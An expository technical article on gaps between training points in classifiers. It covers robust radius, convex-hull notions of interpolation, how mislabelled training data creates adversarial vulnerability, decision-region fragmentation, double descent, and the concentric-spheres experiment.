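# Gaps between training points in classifiers, and what they mean for robustness and safety

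## What a gap between training points is

A classifier is a program that takes a description of something and returns one label from a fixed list. A spam filter labels an email "spam" or "not spam", and a car's camera system labels part of an image "stop sign" or something else. The description is a row of numbers, called features. For example, a 28-by-28-pixel grey image of a handwritten digit becomes a row of 784 brightness values. *Robust Classification in ML* (Pichler and Tagliaferri, 2026) writes a classifier as a function f: X → C, where X is the set of all possible rows of numbers and C is the set of labels.

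Engineers train such a program on examples with known labels, called the training data. A learning procedure adjusts the program's numbers until its answers match those labels. The training data are a finite set of points in X, but the trained classifier gives a label to every point in X. All the inputs that get the same label form that label's decision region, and the decision boundary is the surface where two regions meet. When only one label matters, such as "safe to proceed", the classifier accepts the inputs it gives that label and rejects the others. That label's decision region is then called the accepted set. It contains the accepted training points and a vast number of inputs that nobody has checked. A gap is a set of inputs that lie between accepted training points and that the classifier should accept but rejects.

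### Two meanings of "interpolation"

Researchers use "interpolate" in two senses. In the first, a model interpolates if it fits its training data exactly. In *Memorization With Neural Nets*, Dirksen, Finke and Genzel (2024) define this for two finite classes, where the classifier must return −1 on every training point of one class and +1 on every training point of the other. The definition places no condition on other inputs or on the quality of the labels. They note that common image networks can fit their training images perfectly even after researchers replace the labels with random ones. An interpolating classifier therefore reproduces label noise (wrong labels in the training data) as exactly as it reproduces correct labels.

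In the older sense, which concerns location, interpolation means estimating what lies between the known examples, and extrapolation means estimating what lies beyond them (Ord, 2024, *Interpolation, Extrapolation, Hyperpolation*). A model can interpolate well in this sense without fitting every example, for instance by drawing a smooth curve close to noisy points. It can also fit every example but do badly between them, which produces gaps.

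### Five training points on a line

Suppose the input is a single number. The training data contain accepted points at 1, 2, 4 and 5 and a rejected point at 8. A model that accepts everything from 0 to 2.5 and from 3.5 to 6, and rejects the rest, makes no training errors but rejects 3.

Whether that is a mistake depends on the task, because the five points are equally consistent with a correct rule that rejects 3. If the correct rule accepts every number from 0 to 6, the stretch between 2.5 and 3.5 is a gap, and it causes two problems. The classifier mislabels any input inside the gap, even if nobody has tampered with it. A slight change is also enough to move an accepted input just outside the gap, such as 2.4, into it.

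The robust radius of an input measures how large that nudge must be. It is the distance from the input to the nearest input with a different label:

ρ(x) = inf { |x − x′| : f(x′) ≠ f(x) }

(The "inf" is needed only because rejection starts immediately past the edge of the accepted set.) For an accepted point, the radius is the distance to the nearest gap or to the outer boundary, whichever is smaller. The table gives the radius of each training point under three models that all fit the data perfectly.

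| Training point | Accepts 0–2.5 and 3.5–6 | Accepts 0–6 | Accepts 0.9–5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 1.1 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 2 | 1.1 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| 8 (rejected) | 2 | 2 | 2.9 |

Filling the gap raises the robust radius of points 2 and 4 from 0.5 to 2. It doesn't change the radius of points 1 and 5, because their nearest rejected inputs are beyond the outer boundary. The last model has no gap, but points 1 and 5 have smaller robust radii under it than any point has under the model with the gap. A gap at distance d from a training point therefore limits that point's robust radius to at most d, but a small radius doesn't imply a gap, because an outer boundary drawn too tightly can also cause it.

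Researchers usually test robustness by searching for an adversarial example, an input changed slightly so that the model mislabels it. A successful search puts an upper limit on the robust radius. Establishing a lower limit requires formal verification, a mathematical proof that covers every input in a stated region. Neither method shows the shape of the rejected region, which need not be a small pocket in image networks. In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) found the boundary close to ordinary images across large subspaces of directions.

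A classifier with a large robust radius can still be wrong. A model that accepts every number has an infinite robust radius but gets 8 wrong, and *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers* (2021) makes the same point with a classifier that answers "dogs" to everything. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) therefore use the stricter term "astute" in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*. A classifier is astute at a point, for a given radius, if it labels every input within that radius correctly.

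### Islands, lakes and fjords

On a line, a gap always cuts the accepted set in two. With two inputs, it may not, because the accepted set can extend around the gap. The accepted set is then like land on a map, and the rejected inputs are like water.

The region of inputs that a classifier accepts is disconnected if it consists of separate parts. Any gradual change from an input in one part to an input in another then passes through inputs that the classifier rejects. If those inputs belong to the class, the classifier is wrong to reject them. But a disconnected region can also be correct. For example, the label "unsafe temperature" applies to readings that are too low and readings that are too high, but not to the safe readings in between.

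A hole is a rejected region surrounded by accepted points, like a lake surrounded by land. With two inputs, a path through accepted points still connects any two of them, but a loop around the hole cannot shrink to a point without crossing it. The error is again a false rejection, and a test that only looks for connecting paths will miss it. With three inputs, a loop can slip off a rejected ball, but a closed surface around the ball cannot shrink to a point without crossing it.

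A fjord is a narrow channel of rejected inputs that runs into the accepted region from outside. The accepted region stays connected and has no holes, so a check for connectedness and holes doesn't detect the fjord. The channel may contain very few inputs, in which case ordinary testing will rarely find false rejections there. But every accepted point on its edge has a tiny robust radius. Of the shapes described here, a fjord is the most likely to be missed by random testing but found by a deliberate search.

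An unsupported region is a part of the accepted set that contains no training data, so the label there depends on how the model extends its fit. Such a region can cause false acceptances. If the model on the line accepted everything from 0 to 7.9, it would still fit all five training points, but it would wrongly accept 7. The model that accepts 0 to 6 also has an unsupported region, between 2 and 4, but its labels there happen to be correct. Filling a gap always means accepting inputs without direct evidence, so fixing false rejections this way can cause false acceptances.

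Which of these shapes occur in real networks is an empirical question. *Empirical Evidence for Simply Connected Decision Regions in Image Classifiers* (2026) suggests that each region is in one piece and has no holes.

### Robustness as being inside a region

Pichler and Tagliaferri define robustness by regions, without using distances. A classification is robust at a point if it holds throughout some open neighbourhood of that point, meaning the point lies in the interior of the label's region. An accepted point is borderline if every neighbourhood of it contains rejected inputs. Under the gapped model above, 2 lies in the interior and 2.5 is borderline.

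This describes an edge cleanly but ignores the width of the margin, so 2 and 2.4999 both count as robust. Pichler and Tagliaferri leave the degree of robustness to future work. Hornischer (2026), in *Robustness and trustworthiness in AI*, explains why the omission is serious. A network might compute a continuous score for "stop sign" and accept any image that scores above 0.9. The set of accepted images is then open in the mathematical sense, so every accepted image is an interior point, however badly the network was trained. If robustness requires only some positive radius, however small, and nearness means ordinary pixel distance, then practically every neural network is robust.

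Pichler and Tagliaferri respond by redefining nearness. A person marks the clear instances of a class, and the method builds the smallest system of neighbourhoods that makes those instances robust. In their worked example, three tidy handwritten eights are robust and two sloppy ones are borderline. Nearness then depends on a person's judgement instead of pixel distance. That may well be the right basis, but it doesn't provide a number that anyone can check.

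Requiring one fixed radius at every possible input goes too far in the other direction. Hornischer proves that if the input space is all in one piece, only a classifier that gives every input the same label can meet the requirement. Suppose the model accepts 5. We can move from 5 to 8 in steps shorter than the radius, and robustness means that each step keeps the same label, so the model must accept 8 as well. Any useful classifier therefore has a boundary, and a small change to an input near it can change the label.

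Hornischer also considers a probabilistic version, in which a point's label is robust if it holds for most inputs drawn from around the point. This avoids the trap, but the label of an accepted point beside a thin enough fjord would still count as robust.

### What "between" means with many inputs

On a line, 3 is between 2 and 4, but "between" needs a definition when each input consists of 784 numbers. The standard definition is that a point is between the training points if it lies in their convex hull, the set of all their weighted averages. The hull is a segment for points on a line and a polygon for points in a plane. Classifying an input inside the hull is interpolation, in the sense of location, and classifying one outside it is extrapolation.

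Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, argue that by this definition new inputs are almost never between the old ones. They start from a 1988 theorem by Bárány and Füredi. If N points are spread uniformly at random over a ball in d dimensions, the chance that a new point falls inside their hull tends to 1 when N is larger than 2^(d/2)/d, and to 0 when N is smaller. The threshold is about 11 trillion points in 100 dimensions and around 10^115 in 784. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) gives the intuition that in high dimensions nearly all of an object's volume lies close to its surface, and when points lie on a rim, each falls outside the shape that the others span.

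Balestriero and colleagues tested real images as well as random points in a ball. They ran photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures, through a trained network and kept a random subset of the 512 numbers it computes for each picture. With 10 of those numbers, 90% of the test images fell inside the hull of the training images. With 20 the share was 26%, and with 30 it was 1%. Balestriero and colleagues conclude that being inside the hull has little to do with performance, since the networks also label images outside it well, and they ask for better definitions.

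Real images vary in far fewer ways than they have pixels. Ord illustrates this with the positions of all mobile phones, which are points in three-dimensional space but lie on the Earth's curved two-dimensional surface. The straight line between two phones on opposite sides of the planet runs underground, where there are no phones, so a sensible notion of "between" would follow the surface. Balestriero and colleagues showed that, because of curvature, new points can fall outside the convex hull of the training data even when all the data lie along a single winding curve. How likely this is depends on the dimension of the smallest flat space that contains the curve.

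Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, accepts that calculation but disputes the choice of coordinates. Suppose a quantity varies along a line, and two neurons each respond most strongly to a different value of it. On the line, every value between two training points is inside their convex hull. Plotted by the activity of the two neurons, the same values trace a curve that bows away from the straight segment joining the training points, so every value between them is outside the hull.

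To test this on trained networks, Bonnasse-Gahot took small classifiers of digits and photographs and compressed the 128 activities of their last hidden layer into a few numbers. Eight numbers, and sometimes four, were enough to preserve accuracy, and at that size nearly all the test images fell inside the hull. With sixteen numbers about half did, which allowed a comparison of images inside and outside it. Distance to the nearest training example predicted correct answers, except on some measures for the weakest networks. Hull membership was not a reliable guide, because inputs outside the hull were usually classified correctly if they were close to a training example, and inputs inside it were more likely to be misclassified if they were far from any example.

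The finding about distance is the stronger half of this reply because it also holds in the original 128 activities, before compression. Compression tends to push points into the hull whatever the data are like. Balestriero and colleagues had already shown this with the corners of a high-dimensional cube, each of which lies outside the hull of the others until standard methods reduce the data to two dimensions. Accuracy survives the compression, which partly answers this concern.

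Other work also treats being inside the hull as a matter of degree. *Deep Learning Generalization and the Convex Hull of Training Sets* (2021) finds that test images lie outside the hull but much closer to it than random data do. Hwang and Shin (2024) divide an input's distance from the hull by the average distance between neighbouring training points, and treat a result of 1 or less as inside. *An Extended Validity Domain for Constraint Learning* (2024) discusses trusting a fitted model within an enlarged hull, because the plain hull may be too restrictive. The plain hull can also be too permissive, because regions inside it may have little or no data, as *Everything all at once* (2025) points out.

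Gaps can still exist. Every point on the straight line between two training images is in the convex hull by definition, and a model may reject some of those points. But an even blend of two photographs is not a picture any camera would take, and its correct label may be unclear. Anyone who claims that an image classifier has a gap therefore has to specify a path along which inputs count as "between" and explain why the inputs on that path should get the label.

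### Separated classes leave room for a classifier without gaps

Gaps and fragile points would be unavoidable if examples of different classes sat right next to each other. To check whether they do, Yang and colleagues measured the smallest distance between examples of different classes in four image collections. Distance here means the largest difference in any single pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1. They call data r-separated if any two examples from different classes are at least 2r apart. The table compares the measured distances with the size of change that researchers typically allow in adversarial attacks.

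| Image collection | Typical attack size | Smallest distance between classes in training data | Largest r this allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.37 |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.11 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.047 |
| Restricted ImageNet (photographs) | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.09 |

In every row, the allowed r exceeds the attack size. The SVHN figure excludes three of the 73,257 training images because they were extremely noisy or duplicates with conflicting labels. Restricted ImageNet needed a similar clean-up. *OCCAM* (2024) reports separation in Tiny ImageNet under several distance measures.

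Yang and colleagues then prove that r-separated classes always admit a classifier that is accurate and robust to radius r. The construction for two classes is short. Let d₊(x) be the distance from x to the nearest accepted example and d₋(x) the distance to the nearest rejected one, and define

f(x) = (d₋(x) − d₊(x)) / 2r

The classifier accepts x when f(x) is positive. At any accepted example, d₊ is 0 and d₋ is at least 2r, so f is at least 1. Moving x changes d₊ and d₋ each by at most the distance moved, so f changes by at most 1/r per unit of distance. This maximum rate is the Lipschitz constant of f. Moving an accepted example by less than r therefore lowers f by less than 1, so f stays positive and the label stays the same.

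On the line, the closest pair with different labels is 5 and 8, so r = 1.5. The formula accepts everything below 6.5, including 3, where f = (5 − 1)/3 ≈ 1.33, and every training point has a robust radius of at least 1.5. The first model could therefore have fit all five training points without rejecting 3. So for separated data, gaps come from how a model learns, since the task does not require them.

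The theorem has two practical limits. First, it applies to all the inputs that can occur in each class, but the measurements cover only the images in the collections, as Yang and colleagues acknowledge. Second, it shows that a good classifier exists, but not that training will find it. *Sample Complexity of Adversarially Robust Linear Classification on Separated Data* (2020) describes a case in which many straight boundaries separate two classes perfectly, but only one is as robust as the data allow. Finding that boundary requires examples from near the edges of the classes, but any of the others would be just as accurate. Yang and colleagues blame current training methods for failing to find such a classifier in practice, and found that networks trained for robustness did much better on their training images than on new ones.

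In some datasets, differently labelled examples are not separated, and a single wrong label can be enough to cause this. According to UCSD ML's *Adversarial Robustness for Non-Parametric Classifiers*, data often lack separation when people have extracted the features by hand or by program instead of using raw images or sound. Differently labelled examples then sit close together, and the boundaries of models such as random forests run right beside the data. UCSD ML describes a remedy, which is to delete as few training examples as possible until the rest are separated, and to accept possible errors on the deleted ones.

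## One wrong label in the training data

In the line example, the accepted points are at 1, 2, 4 and 5, and the rejected point is at 8. If someone adds an example at 3 and labels it "reject" by mistake, every interpolating classifier has to reject 3. The simplest such classifier is the nearest-neighbour rule, which gives an input the label of the closest training point. It rejects everything between 2.5 and 3.5, since those inputs are closer to 3 than to 2 or 4, so the wrong label creates the gap that we assumed in the earlier example.

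Without the mislabelled point, the nearest-neighbour rule would accept everything below 6.5, and the robust radius would be 4.5 at the point 2 and 2.5 at the point 4. The mislabelled point cuts both radii to 0.5. A different interpolating classifier could have larger radii, but none above 1, because the mislabelled point is 1 away from each. How far the effect spreads beyond the mislabelled point depends on the model.

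*Overfitting or perfect fitting?* (Belkin, Hsu and Mitra, 2018) compares the nearest-neighbour rule with one that blends labels. In a simple case, three training points form a triangle and one has the wrong label. For each input inside the triangle, the blending rule averages the corner labels, giving closer corners more weight, and picks the label with more than half the weight. The nearest-neighbour rule gives the wrong label to about a third of the triangle, and the blending rule gives it to a quarter. In d dimensions the shares are roughly 1/d and 1/2^d, so with 20 features they are about one twentieth and one millionth.

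However, both pockets extend equally far along an edge from the mislabeled corner to a correctly labeled one, since both rules switch labels at the midpoint. A random test input would almost never land in the blending rule's pocket, but a search from a correctly labeled corner toward the mislabeled one enters it halfway.

### Averaging many fitted trees

A decision tree applies a series of tests to single features, such as whether the first feature is above 0.3. These tests divide the input space into boxes, each with one label. A random forest grows hundreds of trees, each on a random resample of the training data, and takes a majority vote. AdaBoost builds trees one after another, with extra weight on the examples that earlier trees got wrong, and takes a weighted vote. Both methods can fit every training label, including wrong ones, and still predict new inputs well.

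Wyner, Olson and colleagues (2015), in *Explaining the Success of AdaBoost and Random Forests as Interpolating Classifiers*, explain this with what they call a "spiked-smooth" surface. In a random forest, for example, each tree is trained on a resample that contains any given training point with a probability of about 63%. A fully grown tree gives every point in its resample the training label, so with enough trees, a wrong label wins the vote at its own location. If no other wrong labels are nearby, an input next to that point gets the wrong label only when more than about 79% of the trees trained on the point, which is half of all the trees, put the two in the same box. The boxes differ from tree to tree, so this much agreement disappears within a short distance, leaving a narrow spike in an otherwise smooth surface.

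Wyner and colleagues tested this on a square where every point has the same correct label. They spread 400 training points over it and gave 80 of them the wrong label. Nearest neighbour then labelled 79% of the square correctly, AdaBoost 87% and a random forest 94%. With 20 features and 5,000 training points, 1,000 of them mislabelled, AdaBoost got 8 of 10,000 new random inputs wrong and the forest got one wrong.

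The effect also appeared on real data, but it was smaller. On 5,404 recorded vowels, flipping 100 training labels raised the test error of nearest neighbour from 10.5% to 12.6%, AdaBoost's from 9.0% to 10.2%, and the forest's from 9.4% to 10.0%. Trees need to be deep for this to work, because trees with a single split can't isolate one point. In a simulation with five features, AdaBoost made more mistakes with single-split trees than with large ones (141 against 116 per 1,000 inputs).

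These figures all describe random inputs. In the 20-feature simulation, Wyner and colleagues also placed a test input 0.1 away from each of the 1,000 mislabelled training points. Nearest neighbour got all of them wrong. AdaBoost's error on them was much higher than on random inputs, but it kept falling as AdaBoost added trees, even after the error on random inputs was practically zero. Averaging makes the spikes thinner but can't remove them while the model still fits the wrong labels.

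### Rare errors close to every input

Belkin and colleagues prove that a classifier's average error can approach the best possible as the training data grow, while the classifier still makes an error close to every input. They assume that the data have a positive density throughout a bounded region and that every location has some chance of producing a wrong label. The classifier fits every training label, including the wrong ones. One such classifier takes a weighted average of the labels of nearby training points. A point's weight becomes infinite as the distance to it shrinks to zero, so the classifier's prediction at each training point matches that point's label.

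Under these assumptions, as the training set grows, the probability that the classifier disagrees with the best possible rule on a random input falls to zero. But for any fixed distance, however small, the probability that every input in the region has a mislabelled input within that distance approaches one. Belkin and colleagues prove this by covering the region with finitely many small balls. With enough data, there is a wrongly labelled training point in or near each ball, and the classifier reproduces its label.

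The theorem doesn't give the amount of data needed, but a short calculation does. Let q be the share of wrong labels, p the probability that a training example falls in a given neighbourhood, and n the number of training examples. Each example is both in the neighbourhood and wrong with probability qp, so the chance that the neighbourhood contains no wrong label is

(1 − qp)ⁿ ≈ exp(−qpn)

If q = 0.01 and p = 0.001, the neighbourhood contains an average of 0.5 wrong labels with 50,000 examples, and the chance that it contains none is about 61%. With 500,000 examples, the average is 5 and the chance of none is about 0.7%. So collecting ten times as much data of the same quality raises the share of such neighbourhoods with a wrong label from 39% to over 99%, even though the average error may well fall.

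The number of features matters even more than the amount of data. Suppose the data are spread evenly over a cube with sides of length 1, and a neighbourhood contains everything within 0.1 of its centre in each feature. If the neighbourhood doesn't reach the cube's walls, p is 0.2^d. The table shows how many examples are needed for a neighbourhood to contain five wrong labels on average when 1% of labels are wrong.

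| Features | Probability of the neighbourhood | Training examples needed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.04 | 12,500 |
| 3 | 0.008 | 62,500 |
| 5 | 0.00032 | 1.6 million |
| 10 | 0.0000001 | 4.9 billion |

Real data bunch together rather than filling a cube evenly, which makes p larger where most inputs are. A useful guarantee therefore has to account for the distribution of the data.

### A guarantee for any interpolating classifier

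Paleka and Sanyal (2022), in *A Law of Adversarial Risk, Interpolation, and Label Noise*, prove such a guarantee. It concerns the adversarial risk at distance ρ, which is the probability that a random input has some point within ρ to which the classifier gives a label other than the input's correct one. Choose any bounded set C of inputs, and write μ(C) for the probability that an input falls in it. Let N be the smallest number of balls of radius ρ/2 that cover C. If

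n ≥ (8N / (μ(C) · q)) · ln(2N/δ)

then with probability at least 1 − δ, every classifier that fits all the training labels has an adversarial risk of at least μ(C)/4.

The theorem assumes two classes, independent examples from a single distribution, and labels that each flip independently with probability q. It holds for any type of model, learning method and data distribution.

The proof uses the exponential from the previous calculation. Two points in the same ball are at most ρ apart, so one wrong label can expose all the inputs of its class in that ball. Paleka and Sanyal keep only the more common class in C, which has at least half of C's probability. They then drop the balls that hold too little of that class to reliably contain a wrong label. The remaining balls still hold at least half of the class's probability, and therefore at least a quarter of C's, which is the quarter in the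 result.

Suppose 1,000 balls cover all the data, 1% of the labels are wrong and δ is 0.05. The theorem then requires about 8.5 million examples and guarantees an adversarial risk of at least 25%. If the balls held equal shares of the data, about 993 of them would contain a wrong label with only 500,000 examples. The theorem requires 17 times as many because it also covers cases where the data is spread very unevenly across the balls.

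For images, the requirement can't be met in practice if C is the whole input space. MNIST has tens of thousands of images, each with 784 features. With ρ = 0.2, the balls are cubes with sides of 0.2, and covering the space takes 5^784 of them, or about 10^548. Paleka and Sanyal's rough estimate of the number of examples needed is higher, at 10^784.

A better choice of C can make the theorem useful. In Paleka and Sanyal's example, most of the data spread over a large cube, while a fraction r sits in a small cube with sides of length ρ. A single ball covers the small cube, so N is 1 however many features there are. With r = 0.2, q = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, about 14,800 examples are enough to guarantee an adversarial risk of at least 5%. Applying the theorem to a real dataset would therefore require finding dense clusters no wider than the change an attacker can make.

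### How networks respond to wrong labels

Experiments show harm even at sizes where the theorem doesn't guarantee it. In *How benign is benign overfitting?*, Sanyal, Dokania and colleagues (2020) made 4,000 training examples by adding random pixel noise to one image of a 0 and one of a 1. They then flipped some of the labels and trained a small network. When the pixel noise was weak, the examples of each digit were almost identical, so the network couldn't fit the wrong labels. It made few mistakes, with or without an attack. When the pixel noise was strong, the network fitted every label. For a range of noise rates, its ordinary test error stayed close to zero while its error under attack jumped.

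Sanyal and colleagues found the same pattern on the full MNIST dataset. As they randomised more labels, the error under attack rose steeply and the ordinary error rose much more slowly. *The Surprising Harmfulness of Benign Overfitting for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) likewise finds, in a theoretical analysis, that fitting noise can make adversarial risk grow extremely large even when the true function is robust.

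Two further observations in the toy problem suggest that the wrong labels cause the adversarial examples. Sanyal and colleagues plotted the network's internal representation of each input and found that most adversarial examples lay close to mislabelled training points. They also found that after 20 training iterations the network had learned the correct labels but not the wrong ones, and had far fewer adversarial examples than after 160 iterations, when it had fitted all the labels. Stopping training early may therefore protect a network partly because it has not yet fitted the wrong labels.

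Adversarial training, in which the network learns from attacked versions of its training images, works partly the same way. Sanyal and colleagues randomised 15% of the MNIST labels. An ordinary network fitted all of them, while an adversarially trained one failed to fit 997 training images, 994 of which had randomised labels. But 15% of MNIST is several thousand images, so the second network still fitted most of the random labels. Another drawback is that the method leaves some rare but correctly labelled images unfitted. On CIFAR-10, accuracy on unaltered test images fell from 95.3% to 81.6% under the strongest version they tried.

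Sanyal and colleagues stress that cleaning the labels is not enough to make a network robust. Networks can fail even when every label is correct, as the example of two concentric spheres shows.

Paleka and Sanyal used measurements from a CIFAR-10 network to check whether the theorem could explain these results if images vary in only a few ways. The network reached 80% error under attack with 70% label noise and changes of size 0.001, and also with 10% noise and changes of size 0.004. If the data had k dimensions, making the changes four times as large should compensate for having one seventh as much noise, so 4^k should be about 7. That gives k ≈ 1.4, which is far too low for photographs.

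A sharper theorem of the same generality isn't possible either. Paleka and Sanyal describe data spread evenly over a high-dimensional sphere, where random points are far apart. A classifier that follows the correct rule everywhere except at the mislabelled points can fit a number of them that grows exponentially with the dimension, while its adversarial risk still tends to zero. At realistic sample sizes, wrong labels therefore do little harm by themselves, and the harm comes from how real models classify the space around them.

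Paleka and Sanyal illustrate one way this could happen with data that lie along a line in a plane. In their example, the region with the wrong label is shaped like a T standing on the line. Its stem touches the line only at the mislabelled point, but its bar spreads out a small distance above. Inputs under the bar keep their correct label if they move along the line but lose it if they move slightly upwards. A test that uses only realistic inputs, which lie on the line, would find almost nothing wrong. It is less certain whether networks actually learn such shapes.

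The harm also depends on the kind of mistake. Most of these experiments flip labels at random. Paleka and Sanyal prove that this is nearly as harmful as letting an attacker choose which points to mislabel, if the random flips are allowed somewhat more data and twice the distance. Human annotators, however, tend to mislabel unusual images, which have few others near them. Paleka and Sanyal also trained networks on CIFAR-10 labels from human annotators, about 9% of which were wrong, and on labels with random errors at the same rate. The random errors did more damage, while the network with human errors was almost as robust as one trained on the original labels. Experiments with random flips therefore probably overstate the harm from ordinary annotation mistakes.

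### Counting fragments between three images

Attacks measure how close an error is, but they don't show how the space between training images is divided up. Somepalli, Fowl and colleagues (2022), in *Can Neural Nets Learn the Same Model Twice?*, mapped this space by taking three training images and computing the network's label at many points on the plane through them. Each point is a blend of the three images and is coloured by its label. They then counted the separate label regions on these maps, a measure known as fragmentation.

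They trained versions of ResNet-18, a common image network, at widths from 1 to 64, where 64 is the standard size. In one series, 20% of the CIFAR-10 training labels were wrong. At width 4 the network was too small to fit the wrong labels. Near width 10 it could fit most of the training data, and the maps broke up into many small regions, even though the three images that defined each plane had correct labels. By width 20 the regions were smooth again. With clean labels, the maps changed little beyond width 4.

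Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2024), in *Is network fragmentation a useful complexity measure?*, repeated the measurement more systematically. They trained smaller networks of many widths on CIFAR-10, once with the original labels and once with 10% of them changed. For each network they chose 500 triplets of training images, each from a single class, and computed the network's label at 2,500 points on the plane through each triplet. The average number of regions rose and fell with the test error, peaked near the size just large enough to fit the training data, and was higher with the changed labels. Fragmentation also peaked with the original labels, so deliberate label noise strengthens the effect but isn't necessary for it.

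They then asked whether fragmentation can predict how much worse a network does on new images than on its training images. On a public benchmark for this task, the region count averaged 17.0 on the test problems, below three rival measures that scored between 22.9 and 27.3. Two measures based on area did better than the count, at 25.9 each. One of them is the share of the plane with a label that none of the three images has. These scores suggest that the amount of area with such labels matters more than the number of regions. Mouton and colleagues conclude that fragmentation can be a useful measure of a network's complexity but that its cause remains unknown, though they ruled out large weights as a sufficient explanation.

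When all three images come from one class, a gap would appear on the plane as an area the classifier assigns to other classes. Some of that area may not be an error, since the correct label of a blend may be unclear. The plane is also only a two-dimensional slice of a space with thousands of dimensions, so two patches that are separate on the plane may be connected by a path outside it. The patch counts therefore don't prove that a class's region is disconnected.

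### Why the peak comes at the size that just fits

The rise and second fall of test error as models grow is called double descent. *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off* (2018) made it widely known. The line example shows why gaps might follow the same pattern. Without the point at 8, the training points are 1, 2, 4 and 5, each with a target score of +1, and the mislabelled point 3, with a target score of −1. The model accepts an input when its fitted curve is above zero.

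| Curve | Fits all five labels? | Inputs it rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Best straight line | No | None |
| Best parabola | No | None |
| Polynomial of degree 4 | Yes, and only one such curve does | Below 0.86, from 2.34 to 3.66, and above 5.14 |
| Straight segments between neighbouring points, level beyond the ends | Yes, as one of many possible curves | From 2.5 to 3.5 |

The line and the parabola are not flexible enough to fit the wrong label, so they still classify 3 as +1. The polynomial of degree 4 has five adjustable numbers for five labels, so it can fit them all in only one way. To get down to −1 at 3 and back up to +1 on both sides, it has to fall below zero again just beyond 1 and 5. The robust radius at 5 is now only 0.14, even though 5 is two units from the wrong label. A more flexible model can fit the same labels in many ways, some of which confine the errors to the area near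 3.

Even if better fits exist, training may not find one. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) points out that when a linear model has more adjustable numbers than training examples, infinitely many settings fit the data perfectly. It also notes that larger models can be more compressible, meaning they can be described more simply. If training favors simple fits, that would explain why fragmentation falls again. This is a plausible explanation of Somepalli and colleagues' maps, but nobody has yet traced it through the weights of a real network.

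Researchers also dispute how much of double descent comes from model size. *A U-turn on Double Descent* (2023) re-examined the original experiments with trees, boosting and linear regression, and found that something else about the model or its training changed exactly at the threshold. *A Rigorous, Tractable Measure of Model Complexity* (2026) suggests that an early MNIST experiment may have a similar flaw, since the method for setting the network's starting weights changed at the same point. But it still finds double descent in boosted trees and in networks whose starting weights are all set by the same method.

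The peak is easy to avoid in practice. According to *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025), it generally doesn't appear when researchers scale up language models or image transformers, and early stopping can remove it. The standard ResNet-18 is more than six times as wide as the version with the most fragmented maps. A network of that size probably avoids the worst fragmentation, but if it still fits its wrong labels, inputs near the mislabeled examples remain at risk of misclassification.

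## Two concentric spheres

A network's errors can be rare and still lie close to most inputs, even when every training label is correct. Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) demonstrated this with an artificial task in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*. Each input is a point in 500-dimensional space, given by its 500 coordinates. The two classes form concentric spheres around the origin, with half the points on a sphere of radius 1 and half on a sphere of radius 1.3. A short program could solve the task by comparing a point's distance from the origin with 1.15. Because the labels are exact and the true rule is simple, any errors can be attributed to the model rather than to wrong labels or a complicated task.

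A network with two hidden layers of 1,000 units each, trained on 50 million random points, made no errors on 10 million new points from each sphere. The true error rate on either sphere is therefore probably below about 3 in 10 million.

A deliberate search did find errors. It started from a random point and repeatedly moved it in the direction that most increased the network's loss, the measure of error that training reduces. After each step, it returned the point to its original distance from the origin, so the point stayed in its class. On the inner sphere, the nearest error was 0.18 away on average. By comparison, the closest pair among 10,000 random points on that sphere was 1.25 apart.

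Even an ideal boundary, halfway between the spheres, is only 0.15 from each, so a small robust radius is expected here. Surprisingly, the errors lie on the inner sphere itself, at points that random sampling could have produced. These errors are gaps in the accepted set for the label "inner".

Gilmer and colleagues drew flat slices through the space. The network's boundary was close to the ideal circle in a slice along two random directions, but in a slice along two directions that the search had found, the network labelled the whole outer circle "inner". Such errors still take up almost no area, because a random point hardly ever lies near one particular plane. The search found no errors below 100 dimensions, though that doesn't prove there were none. At 100 dimensions, the average distance to an error settled at about 0.7.

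Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, trained a network on two concentric spheres until it labelled new points well, then moved each training point straight across to the other sphere. The network gave the moved points their old labels, which were now wrong. This happened with training sets of up to 65,536 points. *Uniform Convergence, Adversarial Spheres and a Simple Remedy* (2021) notes that the moved points have the same distribution as fresh data, because the data are spread uniformly over both spheres. The network therefore labels one random-looking set well and fails completely on another.

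### Wrong coefficients that cancel out

To find out where the errors come from, Gilmer and colleagues trained a simpler model, which they call the quadratic network. After a rotation of the axes, its output is

α₁z₁² + α₂z₂² + … + α₅₀₀z₅₀₀² − 1

where the z's are the rotated coordinates of the input and the α's are coefficients that depend on the trained weights. The network answers "outer" when the output is positive. On the first axis, the inner sphere has a point where z₁² is 1 and all other terms are zero, so α₁ must be at most 1. The outer sphere has a point there where z₁² is 1.69, so α₁ must be at least 1/1.69, or about 0.59. The same holds for every axis. The network is perfect exactly when all 500 coefficients lie between 0.59 and 1.

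With 50 million training points, the quadratic network met this condition. With 1 million, it still made no errors on 20 million test points, but most of its coefficients were out of range. (The paper's text counts 325 wrong coefficients and estimates an error rate of 10⁻²⁰, while a caption gives 394 and 10⁻¹¹.)

This can happen, for example, if the first 250 coefficients are 0.4 and the other 250 are 1.2, so that all 500 are wrong. If A is the share of a point's squared length in the first 250 coordinates, the sum for a point on the inner sphere is 0.4A + 1.2(1 − A). This exceeds 1, and so causes an error, only when A is below 0.25. For a random point, A is close to one half, with a typical deviation of 0.03, so the low coefficients offset the high ones and only about one point in 10¹⁷ is an error. But anyone who knows the coefficients can shift squared length from the first 250 coordinates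 to the other 250, and a typical point then reaches an error after a move of 0.26, which turns it by 15 degrees.

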